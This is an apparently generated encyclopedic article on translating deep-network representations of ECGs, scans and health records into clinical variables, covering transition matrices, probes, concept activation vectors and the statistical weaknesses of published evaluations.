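# Interpretable feature transformation in deep learning for healthcare

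## What it means to translate a learned representation into clinical variables

Interpretable feature transformation is a group of methods for making deep neural networks readable in medicine. A deep network turns a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), scan or health record into a long list of numbers and computes a prediction from that list. No clinician can read the list, so the methods convert it into variables that clinicians already use, such as the ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat), the width of the QRS complex (the sharp spike on an ECG that marks the activation of the ventricles), a diagnosis, or a sign on a chest X-ray.

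The list of numbers is the network's *representation* of the patient, written z; many papers call it an embedding. A *clinical variable* is a quantity or finding that clinicians already use and can check themselves. A *translation* is any function t that takes z and returns clinical variables or other named features. A cardiologist can use calipers to check a reported QRS width of 150 milliseconds, but has no way to check the 212th number in z.

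### Learned patient representations since 2016

Older prediction models in medicine used features that people designed. *Deep EHR* (Shickel, Tighe and colleagues, 2017) describes designing these features as laborious and dependent on trial and error, and contrasts it with deep learning, which derives features from the data. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes the same shift in electrocardiography, where the network received the raw signal instead of a table of intervals and amplitudes.

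*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) trained a stack of three autoencoders on the health records of about 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The records held 41,072 descriptors (diagnosis codes, drugs, procedures, lab tests and topics from clinical notes). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. During training, the team set random entries of the input to zero so that the network had to fill them in. The trained network represented each patient as 500 numbers.

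A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then used the 500 numbers to predict which of 78 diseases each of 76,214 other patients would develop within a year. Its mean AUROC was 0.773, compared with 0.659 for a forest that used the raw descriptors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Miotto and colleagues conceded that the learned features are "not easily interpretable" and proposed pairing the system with a feature selection tool to show clinicians what drove a prediction.

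Si, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Representation Learning of Patient Data from Electronic Health Records (EHR)*, found 49 studies using this approach up to the end of 2019, with the yearly count almost doubling from 2015 on. Progress in making the representations readable was slower. Eight of the 49 studies offered t-SNE plots, which place similar patients close together but have axes with no meaning.

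Shickel and colleagues listed interpretability among the limitations of deep learning in healthcare as early as 2017. In *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) argue that clinicians need to judge a recommendation before they act on it. They also cite the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as a source of a "right to explanation", but note that its text does not define what an explanation is.

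### One ECG, from signal to output

In *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021) studied two networks small enough to follow from end to end. One estimates a patient's age from an ECG and the other the patient's sex. The input x is a ten-second recording from 12 leads (electrical views of the heart), each sampled 500 times a second, or 60,000 voltages in all. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal, reduce these to 640 numbers, called z. The last layers combine z into the output y, which is an age in years for one network and a probability of being male for the other.

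For the same recordings, the hospital's ECG software had stored 245 familiar measurements of wave heights, areas, durations and intervals. So each ECG had two descriptions, one with 640 unnamed numbers and one with 245 named ones.

The 640 numbers in z lack names because training adjusts z only so that the last layers can compute the right answer from it, and nothing rewards the network for keeping each finding in a single number. If the network's last step is a weighted sum, y = w·z, we can mix the numbers with any invertible matrix R, so that z′ = Rz, and undo the mixing in the weights, w′ = (R⁻¹)ᵀw. Then w′·z′ = w·z, so every patient gets the same prediction, but each number can now stand for something else. *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) gives superposition as a further reason. A network can represent more features than it has numbers, so each number has to respond to several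 unrelated features.

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) measured how widely the information is spread across z in six ECG foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many recordings and reused for many tasks. In each model, z contains 768 numbers. A linear model using all 768 predicted 49 standard ECG measurements with a mean absolute correlation of 0.65 to 0.77, depending on the network. The best single number for each measurement gave a mean absolute correlation of only 0.30 to 0.42.

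Some single numbers in a learned representation track a clinical finding almost well enough to be named after it. Duan and colleagues analyzed a model in *CADENCE* whose final layer has 768 numbers, one of which identifies sinus bradycardia (a slow but otherwise normal rhythm) with an AUROC of 0.957. For an old infarct in the inferior wall of the heart, the best single number reaches 0.642, and all 768 together reach 0.896.

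### Heat maps and SHAP

The most common way to explain a medical network is to score its inputs without interpreting z. Jin and colleagues define this family of methods, *input attribution*, as finding the contribution R_i of each feature x_i in an input x = [x₁, …, x_N] to one chosen output S_c. The simplest version takes the absolute gradient |∂S_c/∂x_i|, which measures how much the output changes when x_i changes slightly. SHAP, a method based on game theory, averages the effect of adding a feature over the possible combinations of the other features. For a scan or an ECG, the scores are shown as a heat map.

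A heat map can highlight a sensible part of an ECG without showing which property of it the network used. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2020) shows a map for premature ventricular complexes, which are early extra beats from the ventricles, and it highlights the extra beat in all the leads. But the beat is early, wide and oddly shaped, so the same highlight would fit a network that relies on any one of those properties. A translation returns values for the properties themselves, such as a width or an interval. It also describes the learned representation z, which may feed dozens of different predictions, whereas a heat map covers one prediction at a time. Duan also warns that attribution methods can fail sanity checks in which an experimenter scrambles the network's weights and looks for a change in the map.

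SHAP works on any set of features, including the numbers in z, but its results are hard to use when those numbers have no clinical names. *NeuroECG* (2026) predicts neurological outcome after cardiac arrest in 412 patients, from a few clinical facts plus a compressed ECG representation. A shockable heart rhythm ranked first, with 25.4% of the total SHAP importance, and age ranked second, with 9.0%. The highest-ranked ECG components were numbers 49, 32 and 25. Together the ECG components held 58% of the importance, but the study could not yet tie any of them to a pattern in the waveform. Translating the components into clinical variables would make the same SHAP analysis far more useful.

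### Sorting the methods

Methods of translation differ in where the variables come from and in when the translation enters the network.

| | Fitted to a finished network | Trained into the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts choose the variables** | Transition matrices, linear probes, concept directions, rules on chart variables | Concept bottleneck models |
| **The variables come from the data** | Sparse autoencoders | Autoencoders with a few factors that researchers name afterwards |

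A transition matrix, fitted by least squares, converts network features into expert-defined ones. A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a single variable from a frozen representation z. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A sparse autoencoder represents z using a few active features from a large learned set.

When experts list the clinical variables in advance, everyone knows what each one is supposed to mean, but the translation misses anything the network detects that isn't on the list. Features learned from the data can cover what the list misses, though someone has to name them and may name them wrongly. Fitting a translation to a network that is already trained doesn't change the network's accuracy, but the translation may not describe what the network computes. Building the variables into the network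 during training forces the prediction to pass through them. This requires training a new network and usually labeling every variable for every training patient.

### Four tests of a translation

To test whether ECG measurements could be recovered accurately from the network's 640 numbers, Attia and colleagues fitted a linear model for each measurement on 50,000 recordings and checked it on another 50,000. They scored each model by R², the share of the variation in a measurement that the model accounts for: R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)², where v is the true value, v̂ the recovered one and v̄ the mean. A perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. For the sex network, R² was up to 0.86 for the height of the R wave and 0.75 for QRS duration. It was only 0.37 for the PR interval, the delay between atrial and ventricular activation, so a clinician should not trust a PR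 interval translated from this network's 640 numbers.

Researchers usually score yes-or-no findings with AUROC. When a translation and a clinician both assign categories, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If both call 90% of ECGs normal, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

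Clinical variables are *sufficient* if the model's output can be reproduced from them alone. Attia and colleagues tested this by training "student" models to imitate each network's output from the 245 measurements. For age, a linear student reached an R² of 0.57 and a small neural network reached 0.70; for sex, they reached 0.49 and 0.69. The measurements were those stored by the hospital software, so these results evaluate the choice of variables rather than a translation computed from the learned representation z.

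The student models therefore fail to explain about 30% of the variation in the networks' output. Attia and colleagues offer three explanations: the networks found signal features that cardiologists have no names for, the definitions of the standard measurements are too loose, or the networks learned false associations from the training data. A more mundane explanation is also possible, because the software takes its measurements from one averaged beat per recording, which removes much of the variation between beats.

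A variable is *decodable* if it can be predicted from z, but a decodable variable doesn't necessarily affect the network's output. In the same study, the age network's z predicts the average interval between beats with an R² of 0.835, higher than for any other measurement, although heart rate has practically no relation to age in these patients (R² below 0.001). The network may use heart rate to interpret other intervals, some of which shorten as the heart speeds up, or heart rate may just be hard to keep out of any summary of an ECG. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an intervention, in which researchers change heart rate inside z and observe the effect on the output.

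Duan and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the ECG model's final-layer representation, rewrote the representation as sparse features, and set the feature that contributed most to the prediction to zero. On 80 ECGs with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex, the log-odds of that diagnosis fell by 0.62, while removing a matched random feature left them unchanged. The result is weaker than it looks because the predictor and decoder are both linear, which means the size of the fall largely follows from how the team picked the feature. The predictor was also the team's addition rather than part of the original model.

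*Stability* is whether a second fit gives the same features, and it matters most for features that come from the data. Duan trained each sparse autoencoder three times from different random starting points. On ECGs from a Boston hospital, individual features from two runs matched with an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical directions. The subspaces spanned by the most active features agreed much better, with overlaps of 0.70 to 0.78. A name given to a feature in one run may therefore not fit any single feature in the next.

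### The data processing inequality

Papers on translation sometimes report that predictions improved once the network's numbers became readable. Information theory limits what such a gain can mean. Let Y be an outcome, such as death within a year, and let Z be the representation, now treated as a random quantity that varies from patient to patient. The mutual information I(Y; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. For any translation t computed from Z alone, the data processing inequality holds:

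I(Y; t(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z)

In words, a translation can lose information about the outcome but cannot add any. The proof is short. Write T for t(Z) and expand the information that Z and T jointly carry about Y in two orders:

I(Y; Z) + I(Y; T | Z) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; Z | T)

The second term on the left is zero because Z determines T. The last term on the right is never negative and equals the information that the translation discards. Using expert labels to fit t influences the function but does not remove the limit, because the function's output for a new patient still depends on z alone.

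The inequality limits how much information the features can hold, but a classifier may use only part of the information it receives. An apparent gain must therefore come from the readout (the model that makes predictions from the features), from chance, or from other data. In Deep Patient, the gain was large. Its 500 features are a function of the raw record, so they hold no more information about a patient's future than the record does, but using them raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.773. The random forest could use 500 dense columns more effectively than 41,072 mostly empty ones, and the function that produced the dense columns was learned from the records of hundreds of thousands of other patients.

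*CADENCE* reports a smaller gain of the same sort, from a mean AUROC of 0.929 with the original representation to 0.946 with sparse features. The ECG model cuts each recording into 1,200 pieces, one for every tenth of a second in each lead, and computes 768 numbers for each piece. Duan and colleagues averaged these numbers over the pieces for the original representation, but took each sparse feature's maximum, which preserves the signal from a single premature beat that averaging would dilute.

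The results by diagnosis fit that account. Scores rose for premature beats (0.915 to 0.946) and for inferior infarcts, which show up in only some of the leads (0.896 to 0.943). The score for atrial fibrillation, which runs through the whole recording, barely changed (0.973 to 0.974), though it also had little room to improve.

*ECG-InterpBench* reports a drop instead of a gain. Duan applied the same kind of linear readout to z and to the full sparse code, and the code kept 80 to 87% of z's correlation with the 49 ECG measurements. This is an indirect measure of lost information, since a non-linear readout might recover part of the difference.

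## Fitting a matrix from network features to expert-defined features

The simplest translation is a single matrix. Researchers run a trained network on data from a set of patients and make two tables, one of the network's features for each patient and one of the same patients' clinical variables. Least squares finds the matrix that best converts the first table into the second. Multiplying a new patient's features by this matrix gives estimates of the clinical variables. Barmak, Krak and colleagues (2024) called it a transition matrix in *Toward explainable deep learning in healthcare through transition matrix and user-friendly features* and tried it on heartbeats from ECGs and on MRI scans of the heart.

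### The calculation

Let A be a matrix with one row for each of m training patients (or heartbeats) and one column for each of k network features. Barmak and colleagues take these features from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Let B have the same m rows and one column for each of l clinical variables. The goal is a matrix T, with k rows and l columns, such that

AT ≈ B

If A were square and invertible, T would be A⁻¹B. A is almost never square, so the method uses the pseudo-inverse A⁺, which exists for every matrix.

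1. Factor A by singular value decomposition, A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ, which measure how far the rows of A extend along each direction.
2. Transpose Σ, replace every non-zero σ with 1/σ to get Σ⁺, and compute A⁺ = VΣ⁺Uᵀ.
3. Compute T = A⁺B.
4. For a new patient with network features a, compute b = aT.

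This is ordinary least squares, which finds the T that minimizes the total squared error ‖AT − B‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives AᵀAT = AᵀB. If the columns of A are linearly independent, AᵀA has an inverse, and the solution T = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀB equals A⁺B. Otherwise, many matrices reach the same minimum, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares.

The squared error is a sum over the columns of B, so each column of T depends on only one clinical variable. Fitting a transition matrix for 20 variables is therefore the same as fitting 20 separate linear regressions. Attia and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to their 245 ECG measurements, but included an intercept. Without one, the model would predict an ejection fraction of zero for a patient whose features were all zero. Adding a column of ones to A provides the intercept.

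Because the regressions are separate, their results can contradict each other. Substituting for T gives b = (aA⁺)B, so every translated value is a weighted sum of the training patients' values, with the same weights for every variable. Suppose a new patient's weights are one half for each of two training patients and zero for the rest. The first patient's left ventricle holds 100 ml when full and 40 ml after contracting, an ejection fraction of 60%. The second patient's holds 300 ml and 240 ml, an ejection fraction of 20%. The translation gives volumes of 200 ml and 140 ml and an ejection fraction of 40%, but those volumes imply 30%. The MRI variables of Barmak and colleagues include both volumes and the ejection fraction, so anyone using the translation could check whether they agree.

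Small singular values cause a further problem, because step 2 turns them into large multipliers. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Radiuk, Barmak and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with nine rows and five features, where the largest singular value is 8.67 and the smallest is 0.0999. Their inverses are 0.115 and 10.0, so the pseudo-inverse amplifies an error along the weakest direction about 87 times as much as an equal error along the strongest.

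### Origins in digits, news articles and flowers

*Explainable Deep Learning* introduced the method for data that has two models, a deep network and a simpler model whose features people can understand. The main test used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each of 10,000 images, A contained 490 network features and B contained the 784 pixel values, so the test was whether T could reconstruct each image from the network's features.

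On 1,000 test images, the redrawn digits had a mean structural similarity of 0.697 to the originals, where 1 means identical, with scores from about 0.35 to 0.90. The mean peak signal-to-noise ratio was 17.94 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 32 gray levels out of 255. The redrawn digits kept their general shapes but had rough edges and uneven strokes. The 490 features are ten maps of 7 by 7 cells, so each feature corresponds to a place in the image, which makes redrawing easier. The study doesn't compare the results with the average image of each digit. That comparison would show how much information the features keep beyond the digit's identity, because T could draw an average 3 for every 3 from the identity alone.

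The second test used a fake-news dataset for judging whether an article agrees with a headline, disagrees with it, discusses it or is unrelated to it. T converted 768 features of RoBERTa, a language model, into 1,024 word weights. Classification from the translated features reached an average F1 score of 77.76%, compared with 77.71% for a published RoBERTa classifier. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The difference of 0.05 points is too small to mean much, and the paper reports no error for the individual word weights.

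The third test did not use a deep network. The team reduced four measurements of 150 iris flowers to two dimensions, drew a line on the plot between one species and the other two, and used a transition matrix to map the line back into four dimensions. The resulting boundary separated that species from the others, but the species was already clearly separate on the plot.

Radiuk and his coauthors acknowledge two limits that matter for medicine. The method requires the network's features to already separate the classes well, and the team had not tested it on predicting continuous quantities (regression), although most clinical variables on an ECG or scan are continuous.

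### How experts build B

Hospitals often have a deep network but no readable model to pair with it. Barmak and colleagues therefore use a table of variables chosen by experts instead. A panel lists candidate variables from clinical guidelines and sets the numerical ranges that distinguish one diagnosis from another. The panel then decides how to measure each variable, tests the measurements on part of the data, and has several experts measure the same samples to see whether they agree. The final values fill B. The variables should be clinically relevant, measurable, distinct from one another and acceptable to the whole panel.

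For the ECG experiment, the panel chose three signs of a premature ventricular beat:

- There is no P wave, the small wave from the atria, before the QRS complex.
- The QRS complex lasts at least 120 milliseconds and has an abnormal shape.
- A full compensatory pause follows, so that the next normal beat arrives on schedule.

In *ECG Arrhythmia Classification and Interpretation using Convolutional Networks for Intelligent IoT Healthcare*, Kovalchuk, Barmak and colleagues used the open-source package NeuroKit2 to detect P waves and measure the intervals between beats. For the QRS complex, they tried overlaying normal and premature beats and applying principal component analysis, which compresses data into a few dimensions, but neither method separated the two kinds of beat cleanly. They settled on a neural network to recognize wide, deformed complexes. One of the three readable signs is thus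 the output of another network, so that network's error rate matters as much as the translation's.

The pause has a different problem, because its column of B depends on the diagnosis that it should help to explain. The rule for a full pause is RR_prev + RR_next ≈ 2 × RR_n, where RR_prev and RR_next are the intervals before and after the premature beat and RR_n is the normal interval. If the normal interval is 800 milliseconds and a beat comes after only 500, a full pause of 1,100 brings the total to 1,600. But an ordinary beat in a regular rhythm also satisfies the rule, since 800 + 800 is 1,600. The rule is therefore informative only for a beat that someone has already identified as premature, and Barmak and colleagues do measure both intervals from such a beat.

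In the MRI experiment, cardiologists filled in 20 variables for each training patient. They cover the volumes of both ventricles before and after contraction, their ejection fractions, the mass of the heart muscle, several ratios and eight measures of wall thickness. Some, such as the standard deviation of the standard deviation of wall thickness, would be unfamiliar to most clinicians. Several others are calculated from other variables, which fits poorly with the requirement that variables be distinct. Barmak and colleagues acknowledge that correlated variables make the explanations less clear.

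### The ECG and MRI experiments

The ECG network sorts heartbeats into nine classes. Its data come from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which contains 48 half-hour recordings from 47 patients, with a cardiologist's label for every beat. The network receives each beat with the beats before and after it, because a single beat doesn't show a pause. It classified 99.13% of the test beats correctly. Premature ventricular beats made up 2,937 of the 52,180 training beats and 1,097 of the 18,595 beats in the test set of Kovalchuk and colleagues.

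The MRI network adapts a design for outlining the heart muscle, which Slobodzian, Radiuk and colleagues developed in *Myocardium Segmentation using Two-Step Deep Learning with Smoothed Masks by Gaussian Blur*. It sorts patients into five classes, with a test accuracy above 96.5%. Barmak and colleagues tested the translation for only one of these classes, dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the left ventricle is enlarged and pumps weakly.

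| | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows | 52,180 beats | 100 patients |
| Network features | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Expert variables | 3 | 20 |
| Test rows | 18,595 beats | 50 patients |
| Kappa between the network's classes and the expert labels (95% interval) | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) | 0.87 (0.83–0.91) |
| Kappa between classes from the translated variables and the network's classes (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) |

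In their abstract, Barmak and colleagues present 0.89 and 0.80 as agreement with expert annotations. In the body of the paper, they define both numbers as how often the classes derived from the translated variables match the network's own classes, whether or not the network is right. The paper doesn't report how well the translated variables agree with the experts.

For the MRI scans, the possible range of agreement between the translation and the experts is wide. If 10 of the 50 test patients have dilated cardiomyopathy, a kappa of 0.80 means that the translation and the network differ on about three patients, and a kappa of 0.87 means that the network and the experts differ on about two. The translation could then differ from the experts on one to five patients, which corresponds to a kappa from about 0.94 to 0.69.

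The fall in kappa from 0.98 to 0.89 in the ECG experiment is also hard to interpret. With the test set's class proportions, an accuracy of 99.13% across the nine classes gives a kappa of 0.98, so that figure probably covers all nine classes. The three signs, however, can only identify premature ventricular beats. If so, the two kappas come from different tasks, and the difference between them doesn't measure what the translation loses.

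Neither experiment reports the error for any single variable, so a clinician who reads a translated ejection fraction of 40% can't tell whether the typical error is 2 percentage points or 15. Attia and colleagues, by contrast, scored how well single ECG measurements were recovered.

The experiments also don't show whether the expert variables are sufficient to reproduce the network's decisions. The translation starts from the penultimate layer, which already encodes the network's decision, so the translated variables can encode it too, even if the real measurements could not. A fairer test would be to classify patients from the values the experts measured and compare the results with the network's. Attia and colleagues' student models did this with measurements from the hospital software. Barmak and colleagues had the same kind of data in B, so they could have added this comparison with little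 extra work.

### Fitting 1,024 features to 100 patients

The MRI fit has about ten times as many network features as patients. With so many features, least squares can match any table at all. If the 100 rows of A are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse is A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, and so

AT = AAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹B = B

The derivation gives an exact fit on the training patients whatever values B contains. T would still reproduce every value if we shuffled the ejection fractions among the patients or replaced them with random numbers. A close fit on the training patients is therefore no evidence that the network's features contain these variables.

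With 52,180 beats and 8,192 features, the ECG fit can match a fair amount of noise, though it can't match everything exactly. Fitting k independent features to a column of random numbers gives an expected R² of about k/m on the m training rows, which here is 8,192/52,180, or 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.013 for Attia and colleagues, who had 50,000 ECGs and 640 features.

Barmak and colleagues computed their kappas on test data, so overfitting on the training rows doesn't invalidate them. But 50 test patients can't support the interval they report for MRI. An approximate standard error for kappa is

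SE(κ) ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose again that 10 of the 50 patients have dilated cardiomyopathy and that the translation assigns the diagnosis equally often. Chance agreement is then p_e = 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.80 requires an observed agreement of p_o = 0.68 + 0.80 × 0.32 = 0.936. The standard error is √(0.936 × 0.064/50)/0.32 ≈ 0.108, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.59 to the maximum of 1. The reported interval, 0.76 to 0.84, is too narrow by a factor of about five, and an interval that narrow would require about 1,400 patients. If half of the patients had the disease, the reported interval would still be too narrow by a factor of about four.

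The ECG interval also extends exactly 0.04 on either side of the estimate, although the test set has 372 times as many rows. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the two intervals should differ greatly. The same formula gives about 0.014 on either side for the ECG test set, but it treats the beats as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the beats come from only 47 people, and beats from the same person are similar.

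Kovalchuk and colleagues' data split makes this worse. They cut the recordings into segments of 8,000 samples, about 22 seconds each, and assigned 80% of the segments to training and 20% to testing. They don't mention separating the segments by patient. A half-hour recording yields about 81 segments, so nearly every patient must have contributed to both sets. The network and the transition matrix could both benefit from quirks of a patient's waveform that were already in the training data, so performance on new patients would probably be lower.

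### When the translation only repeats the diagnosis

A translation can score well on test patients without measuring the expert-defined features. For example, among four patients, a network with two features might assign (1, 0) to the two with weak hearts and (0, 1) to the two with healthy hearts.

| Patient | Network features | Measured ejection fraction (%) | Translated ejection fraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
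| 1 | (1, 0) | 30 | 33 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 36 | 33 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 58 | 61 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 64 | 61 |

Here AᵀA is twice the identity matrix, so A⁺ = ½Aᵀ, and the two entries of T are (30 + 36)/2 = 33 and (58 + 64)/2 = 61. Each patient's translated value is therefore the average for their class. Every estimate is off by 3, so the total squared error is 36. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 47 sum to 820, so R² is 1 − 36/820 ≈ 0.96. If we call any ejection fraction below 45% abnormal, all four patients get the same classification from the translated values as from the measured ones, so kappa is 1.

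Both scores look excellent, but the translation doesn't distinguish patient 1 from patient 2. It restates the diagnosis in the units of a measurement. Swapping the two patients' ejection fractions would leave T unchanged. Patient 2's measured ejection fraction is 36%, but the translation returns 33%. This error could matter clinically, because cardiologists use an ejection fraction of 35% or less as one criterion for implanting a defibrillator.

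Several features of the method make a class echo more likely. Training a classifier favors features that separate the classes, but not ones that preserve differences between patients with the same diagnosis. This effect should be strongest in the penultimate layer, since only the output layer follows it. The experts also choose variables because they differ between diagnoses. Before computing T, the user plots both sets of features in two dimensions and checks that the classes form similar groups, but a pure class echo would pass that check.

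Trained networks sometimes preserve much more information than the class. Attia and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of network features that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the ECG measurements. They found 15 pairs of sums with correlations above 0.85 for the network trained to predict sex, and 13 for the age network. Features that encoded only two classes could produce only one such pair. However, their 640 features come from the last convolutional layer, which is followed by further layers before the output, so the result may not hold for a penultimate layer.

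*Prognostic Significance and Associations of Neural Network–Derived Electrocardiographic Features* used 5,120 features from an ECG network trained on six simple diagnoses to sort patients into three groups. After adjustment for known risk factors, one group had a long-term mortality rate 20% higher than another. This, too, suggests that the features contained information about patients beyond the six labels.

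It is unclear whether the features of Barmak and colleagues contain comparable detail. Kappa for a single diagnosis can't be used to tell, because it can be 1 both for features that only encode the class and for accurate measurements.

### Better ways to fit and check the matrix

A ridge penalty deals with the instability. It adds a cost for large entries in T, so the solution becomes

T = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀB

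where I is the identity matrix and a larger λ means a stronger penalty. In the singular value decomposition, this replaces each multiplier 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ). Take the worked example from *Explainable Deep Learning* and set λ to 0.1. The multiplier for the weakest direction falls from 10.0 to 0.91, while the multiplier for the strongest stays at 0.115. The penalty also gives a unique solution when there are more features than patients. Researchers should put the features on a common scale first and choose λ by testing on patients outside the fit. Barmak and colleagues themselves recommend regularization, the general name for such penalties, as a next step.

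Fitting the translation after shuffling the rows of B across all training patients gives a chance baseline, because the shuffle breaks every link between the network's features and the clinical variables. Shuffling rows only among patients with the same diagnosis is more informative, because it preserves the class averages but breaks the links within each class. If kappa stayed at 0.80 after this second shuffle, class information alone would be enough to achieve it.

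A within-class R² measures how well the translation captures differences among patients in the same class. It uses the usual formula but replaces the overall average with the average for each patient's class. In the four-patient example, the translation's squared errors and the squared deviations from the class averages both total 36, so the within-class R² is 0, even though the ordinary R² is 0.96.

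The error for each variable should also be reported in that variable's own units, such as percentage points for ejection fraction or milliseconds for QRS width. It can then be compared with how much experts disagree when they measure the same patient. The procedure for building B includes a step that would measure this disagreement, but Barmak and colleagues don't report any results from it. For ECGs, all of these tests should use patients who contributed no beats to training.

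NeuroKit2 can look for a P wave directly in a new patient's ECG, and its answer will usually be better than an estimate recovered from 8,192 network features, even if the transition matrix is accurate. *Towards Transparent AI in Medicine* (2025), a later ECG paper from the same research group, presents medically relevant features that can confirm or refute the network's decision, so a doctor could use them to catch a wrong diagnosis. A transition matrix is more useful for studying the network, because it shows which clinical variables the network's features contain, though not which of them affect the output. *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals* (Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues, 2020) approaches that question by preventing a network from learning a known feature.

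### Equivariant transition matrices

Least squares fits each training example as given and doesn't account for how the translated features should change when the input changes in a predictable way. Rotating an image slightly changes the network's features, and the translated features may then change in a way that makes no sense. *Equivariant Transition Matrices for Explainable Deep Learning* (Radiuk, Barmak and colleagues, 2026) adds an equivariance condition to prevent this. A translation is equivariant if rotating the input and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the matching change to the translated features.

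For a small rotation by an angle ε, we can approximate the change in the network's features as a → a(I + εG_A), where the matrix G_A describes how the features respond to rotation. A second matrix, G_B, does the same for the readable features. Rotating first gives a(I + εG_A)T, and translating first gives aT(I + εG_B). The two agree for every a if G_A T = T G_B. The method penalizes departures from this condition along with the ordinary fitting error:

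minimize ‖AT − B‖² + λ‖G_A T − T G_B‖²

Both terms are squares of expressions that are linear in T, so this is still a least-squares problem that singular value decomposition can solve. The problem is larger, however, because the condition ties the columns of T together, so they can no longer be fitted by separate regressions. For the MRI experiment of Barmak and colleagues, this would mean solving for all 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 entries at once.

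In tests on synthetic data and MNIST, the new matrices greatly reduced the violation of the symmetry condition and reconstructed the readable features about as well as before. The published peer-review record shows how narrow these tests were. One reviewer objected that the synthetic dataset had only 15 samples, that the experiments covered only rotations in a plane, and that the main comparison was with the team's own earlier method. The same reviewer asked for a principled way to choose λ, which the team had set to 0.5 using validation data. Another reviewer pointed out that hand-made descriptors may not respond to rotation in the regular way the method assumes, and asked for examples showing that the explanations help human users. Both accepted the paper after revision. (The second reviewer's list also includes questions about soil and climate data, apparently meant for a different manuscript.)

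The experiments included no clinical data. In medicine, the condition would often be simple. For example, rotating a scan doesn't change the patient's ejection fraction, so G_B would be zero for that variable, and T's output for it would have to stay the same when rotation changes the network's features. An ECG has other symmetries. Doubling the recording's gain doubles the height of the R wave but doesn't change the QRS duration, and a good translation should reproduce both effects.

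Symmetry would make a translation more consistent, but it would not prevent a class echo. If the network assigns the same features to a scan before and after rotation, a translation that returns 33% for every weak heart satisfies the symmetry condition exactly.

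## Finding the direction of a single clinical concept, and testing whether the model uses it

Least squares fits each column of a transition matrix separately, so we can study one column at a time. A column holds one weight for each number in the representation z, and these weights define a direction. Patients whose representations lie further along it have a higher estimated value of the column's variable, such as ejection fraction. Researchers use such directions to test whether z contains a concept and whether the network's output depends on it.

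### Linear probes

For a yes-or-no concept c, a linear probe estimates

P(c = 1 | z) = σ(w·z + b)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, using patients for whom c is known. The vector w is the concept's direction. For a continuous measurement the probe is simply v̂ = w·z + b, which is one column of a transition matrix plus an intercept.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed the representations of 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients at a Boston hospital for 24 attributes: age, sex, body mass index, race and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. No patient contributed images to both training and testing. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.942 for sex, 0.83 for distinguishing Black from White patients and 0.774 for heart failure. The heart failure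 figure may be too low, because the team counted the diagnosis if it appeared on any admission, including those after the X-ray.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

A probe of this kind needs a label for every training patient. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) instead lets users define a concept with a small set of example images, sometimes as few as 30. A linear classifier learns to separate these examples from random images using the network's representations of them at one layer. The *concept activation vector*, v_C, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept's side.

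The next step measures how the output responds to a small move in that direction. Let h_k(z) be the network's score for class k, before its conversion to a probability. The sensitivity for an image x with representation z is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(z + εv_C) − h_k(z)] / ε = ∇h_k(z)·v_C

The *TCAV score* (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of images of class k with a positive sensitivity:

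TCAV = |{x ∈ X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

If the sensitivity is positive for 80 of 100 images of severe disease, the score is 0.8.

The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant sign. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, and the network often graded grade 1 eyes as 2. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to make the network rely less on that sign when grading mild disease. The study didn't test whether this would correct the errors.

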